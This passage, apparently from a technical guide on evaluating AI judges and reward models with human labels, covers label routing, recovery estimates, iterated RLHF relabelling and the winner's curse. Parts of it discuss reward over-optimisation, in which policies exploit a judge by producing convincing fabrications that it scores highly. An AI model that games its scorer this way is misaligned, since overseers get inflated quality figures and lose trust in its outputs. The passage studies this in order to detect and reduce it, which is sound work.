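Landesberg simulated such routing on 500 prompts with four answers each. For a quarter of the prompts, the system returned the answer with the best reference label, and for the others it returned the judge's pick. (The reference labels probably came from GPT-5, as discussed earlier, so they stand in for human choices.)

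| How the system chose prompts for labelling | Average quality | Share of possible gain over random routing |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.798 | 0% |
| Smallest gap between the top two scores | 0.800 | 5% |
| Widest interval stated by the judge | 0.808 | 26% |
| Largest actual gain (needs all the labels) | 0.836 | 100% |

The score gap failed partly because the top two scores were tied on 99% of the prompts. A more general difficulty is that

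expected gain = chance that the judge is wrong × loss when it is wrong.

A judge's uncertainty can be high between two nearly equal answers, where a mistake matters little, and low where it makes a serious mistake. The stated interval worked better because it was wider where the judge was wrong more often and where its mistakes were more serious. Its absolute width was unreliable, since the judge's 95% intervals contained the reference label only 74% of the time. The result also held on 150 prompts that Landesberg had set aside, where the interval captured 25% of the possible gain. On mathematics problems, the relationship between interval width and gain was about half as strong.

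Scoring each answer five times and using the spread of the scores worked about as well. But the better routing rule raised average quality by only one point on a 100-point scale, and routing a prompt requires people to assess all four answers. Landesberg considers random allocation a strong baseline for low-stakes uses.

You can't measure the system by simply averaging the labels from routed cases, because those cases aren't a random sample. Landesberg therefore tested random subsets for estimating recovery.

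| Share of 5,000 prompts labelled | Estimated recovery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.0% | 18.8% to 23.2% |
| 50% | 20.0% | 17.0% to 23.0% |
| 25% | 22.2% | 18.1% to 26.2% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 17.3% to 29.1% |

A tenth of the labels was enough to show that this judge was weak at selection. Concentrating the labels on prompts with small score gaps, and weighting them to keep the estimate unbiased, raised the variance by 20% with a quarter of the labels and doubled it with half. A perfect allocation would have cut the variance by 45% and 77%, respectively, but none of the judge's outputs was a good enough guide to that allocation.

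### Labelling the highest-scored outputs

The best place to find errors that a policy could exploit is among the highest-scored outputs. In the earlier best-of-n example, 1% of answers contained a convincing fabrication that the judge scored far above almost everything else. A random sample of 50 answers has only a 39% chance of including one of these. If we rank 5,000 answers by judge score and label the top 50, nearly all 50 will contain a fabrication.

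This shows us which answers best-of-n or training will favour before we optimise harder against the judge. It doesn't measure how common the fabrications are, so we should keep these labels separate from the random sample. We should use the random sample to estimate quality and these labels to decide what to fix in the judge.

The search also covers only outputs that the current policy already produces, so we need to repeat it on later checkpoints.

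### Relabelling in each training round

A team can also use fresh labels to improve the scorer during training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model compared the answers, and the researchers trained a new proxy reward model on the comparisons. They then optimized a 410-million-parameter policy against the proxy, running most settings with eight random seeds.

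The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept positive gold scores even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

Training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but this also meant using four times as much data by the fourth round. Proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions still did much better than the first-round proxy, so labels on the current policy's answers seem to help even without more data. Keeping the old labels helps further.

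Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most reliable choice. Policies trained further from the latest version often failed to recover from earlier over-optimization, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. New labels can improve the scorer without undoing what the policy has already learned, so earlier checkpoints are worth keeping.

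The flattening after three rounds resembles Gao and colleagues' prediction that the benefit of k rounds grows with log k. The experiment doesn't test that prediction directly, because they assumed that each round continues from the last. It also used small models, simulated labels, and trained reward models as scorers. For a prompted AI judge, the equivalent would be to revise its instructions or examples after each round, which Wolf and colleagues didn't study.

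### When to stop or accept an update

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows how misleading it can be to keep every update that improves the measured score when most updates are harmful. If an update really lowers quality by 1.8 points and the measured change has a standard error of 1.8 points, the update still looks like an improvement 16% of the time, even though the measurement is unbiased. When it does, the measurement overstates the change by about 1.53 standard errors on average, or 2.7 points.

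If a team tries 20 such updates, it will accept about three. If their effects are additive, it will record a total gain of about 3 points while quality falls by almost 6. Requiring a measured gain of at least 1.96 standard errors reduces the chance of accepting each harmful update to about 1 in 650. This stricter rule also rejects many small real improvements, so it suits settings where most updates don't help.

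The same reasoning applies to deciding when to stop a training run. With 200 human labels per checkpoint, the test above would detect a five-point drop only about a fifth of the time, so an unchanged human average is weak evidence that quality hasn't dropped. Frequent checks also raise the risk of false alarms. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, while running each at the 0.5% level keeps that chance below 5%.

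Before training starts, it helps to write down how many human labels each checkpoint will get, how large a drop in quality matters, and how many checks there will be. Adding labels until the result looks good would bias the result. Picking the best of many checkpoints also tends to overstate its quality, so the reported figure should come from a new sample.

### Checklist by task

| Task | What to measure | What people should label | When to stop |
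|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating an average | Corrected mean or stratified human average, with its interval | A random sample of the outputs that the average describes | At the number of labels planned for the required margin |
| Comparing two versions | Difference in human-corrected quality | Both versions' answers to the same random prompts | At the number planned for the smallest difference that matters |
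| Choosing among many versions | Quality of the winner on a fresh holdout | New outputs from the winner, after the choice is final | After one holdout test; a new choice needs new labels |
| Best-of-n | Recovery, and the average human label of the picks | All answers to some random prompts, then the judge's picks at several values of n | At the smallest n beyond which the picks hardly improve |
| Filtering | Share of bad outputs kept and of good outputs discarded | Random samples from both sides of the cut-off | At the last cut-off whose upper bound on bad outputs meets the target |
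| Reinforcement learning | Average human label and mean judge error | Random outputs from the current checkpoint, plus a separate set of its highest-scored ones | When human-rated quality stops rising over several planned checks; then return to the best checkpoint and test it on new labels |
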